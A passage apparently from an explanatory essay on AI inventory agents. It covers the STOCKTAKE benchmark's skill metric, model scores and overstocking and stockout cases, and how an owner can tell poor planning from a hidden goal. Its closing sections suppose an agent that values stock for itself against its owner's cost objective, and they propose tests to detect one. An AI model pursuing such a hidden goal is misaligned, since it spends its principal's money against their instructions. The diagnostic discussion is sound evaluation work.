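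Long and colleagues also trained a separate model for each of the four players on that player's own costs, and these models did worse than the untrained model. The researchers attribute this to local objectives, which is plausible, since a retailer that overorders leaves some of the cost to the wholesaler. But their best shared model also learned from each player's own costs. It differed mainly in pooling the experience of all four players, so the objective may not explain the worse results.

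### STOCKTAKE: noticing a problem and overpaying for it

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tests whether an agent misunderstood its situation or understood it and ordered badly, which the beer game cannot show. The agent buys stock for an electronics importer and is told to minimise total cost over 26 weeks. Demand is usually about 20 units a week. Each missed sale costs 20, and each unit costs 1 a week to hold, whether it is in the warehouse or at sea. Six conditions, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, affect costs, but the agent sees only noisy signals of them. It must explain its order in writing every week.

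Deb and Krishnan compare its cost with two reference policies. The simple one ignores the signals and orders up to a fixed level, counting goods on their way:

$$S = \mu L + z\sigma\sqrt{L} = 20 \times 4 + 1.67 \times 4 \times 2 \approx 93$$

where $\mu$ is mean weekly demand, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, $L$ is the number of weeks to cover, and $z$ comes from the cost ratio $20/(20+1)$. The sophisticated policy sees the same signals as the agent and works out the probability of each hidden condition by Bayes' rule. It has one advantage, because it knows the true probabilities behind the simulation. An agent's skill score is

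$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{simple}} - C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{simple}} - C_{\text{Bayes}}}$$

A score of 0 means that the agent did no better than the fixed rule, and 1 that it matched the Bayesian policy. Four models each played the same 50 scenarios once, in runs completed in July 2026:

| Model | Skill | Disruptions noticed | Stockouts in disrupted weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.62 | 88% | 23% |
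| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.49 | 88% | 30% |
| Grok 4.5 | −0.13 | 87% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.23 | 84% | 21% |

The last column combines the published rates for weeks when the model identified the problem and weeks when it did not. All four models detected most disruptions, usually within a week, but two of them spent more than a rule that uses none of the signals.

DeepSeek overstocked in one scenario after a canal closed for two weeks. It identified the closure correctly, then ordered 80 units on top of 117 already in transit. The combined 197 units would last almost ten weeks and were more than twice the fixed rule's target. It also paid for air freight and locked in a shipping rate. It had already committed to these costs by the time it noted that the canal had reopened.

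Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake in another scenario. It ended four weeks in a row with empty shelves, at a cost of 660 to 823 a week. In the second of those weeks, it declined to order more because it was counting on 104 units in transit, which were held up by a congested port. A manager who looked only at total stock, including goods in transit, would have thought the agent was well supplied.

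DeepSeek and Grok's heavy spending seems to reflect poor planning rather than a different goal, such as keeping shelves full at any price. They ran out slightly less often than the other models, but GPT-5.4 ran out almost as rarely at a much lower cost, so the extra money bought very little protection against stockouts. However, the stockout rate does not measure how many sales each stockout lost. Deb and Krishnan did not break down the costs of these two models, so it is unclear how much of the excess came from surplus stock and how much from fees and air freight.

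Related benchmarks are less useful for this question. According to Deb and Krishnan, agents in Vending-Bench, which run a vending machine over some 2,000 messages, eventually lose coherence, and few models survive the 180 days of RetailBench, a simulated supermarket. Neither finding is specifically about overstocking. AIM-Bench is more relevant because its agents show human-like ordering biases, including the tendency to amplify swings in demand.

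### Evidence that would settle the question

In Alibaba's tests on historical data, one version of the system clearly overstocked because it ordered poorly. It had the same objective and data as DeepStock but lacked the built-in ordering rules. Its turnover time was 6.1 days longer than DeepStock's, and its stockout rate was 10.1 points higher. It held too much of some products and too little of others, which a preference for full shelves would not explain. An owner who finds an overfull warehouse can therefore start by checking whether other products are out of stock.

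The owner can test why an agent holds stock by changing the conditions and seeing whether its holdings change. Raising the holding cost would reveal little in STOCKTAKE, because most of the stock covers the wait for deliveries. Even if holding a unit cost as much as missing a sale, the fixed rule's target would fall only from 93 to 80. Shortening the wait would be a sharper test, because the target would drop to about 49 if goods arrived in one week instead of three. An agent that wanted stock only to serve customers should then cut its holdings by nearly half, while one that valued stock for itself would have no reason to.

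The owner could also ask the agent to forecast, before each order, how much stock will be left in a month and what it will cost. An agent that forecasts a shortage and ends up with a surplus has made a mistake. Ordering despite a correct forecast of a costly surplus is harder to excuse, although the STOCKTAKE results show that language models sometimes fail to act on their own correct reasoning.

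The last three weeks of a STOCKTAKE run would be especially revealing about the agent's goal. Goods sent by sea in those weeks arrive after the run has ended, so they add cost without serving any customer. An agent might order them because it has lost track of the date. But if it states the correct date and arrival time in its written explanation and still repeatedly orders the goods, a different goal explains the orders much better.
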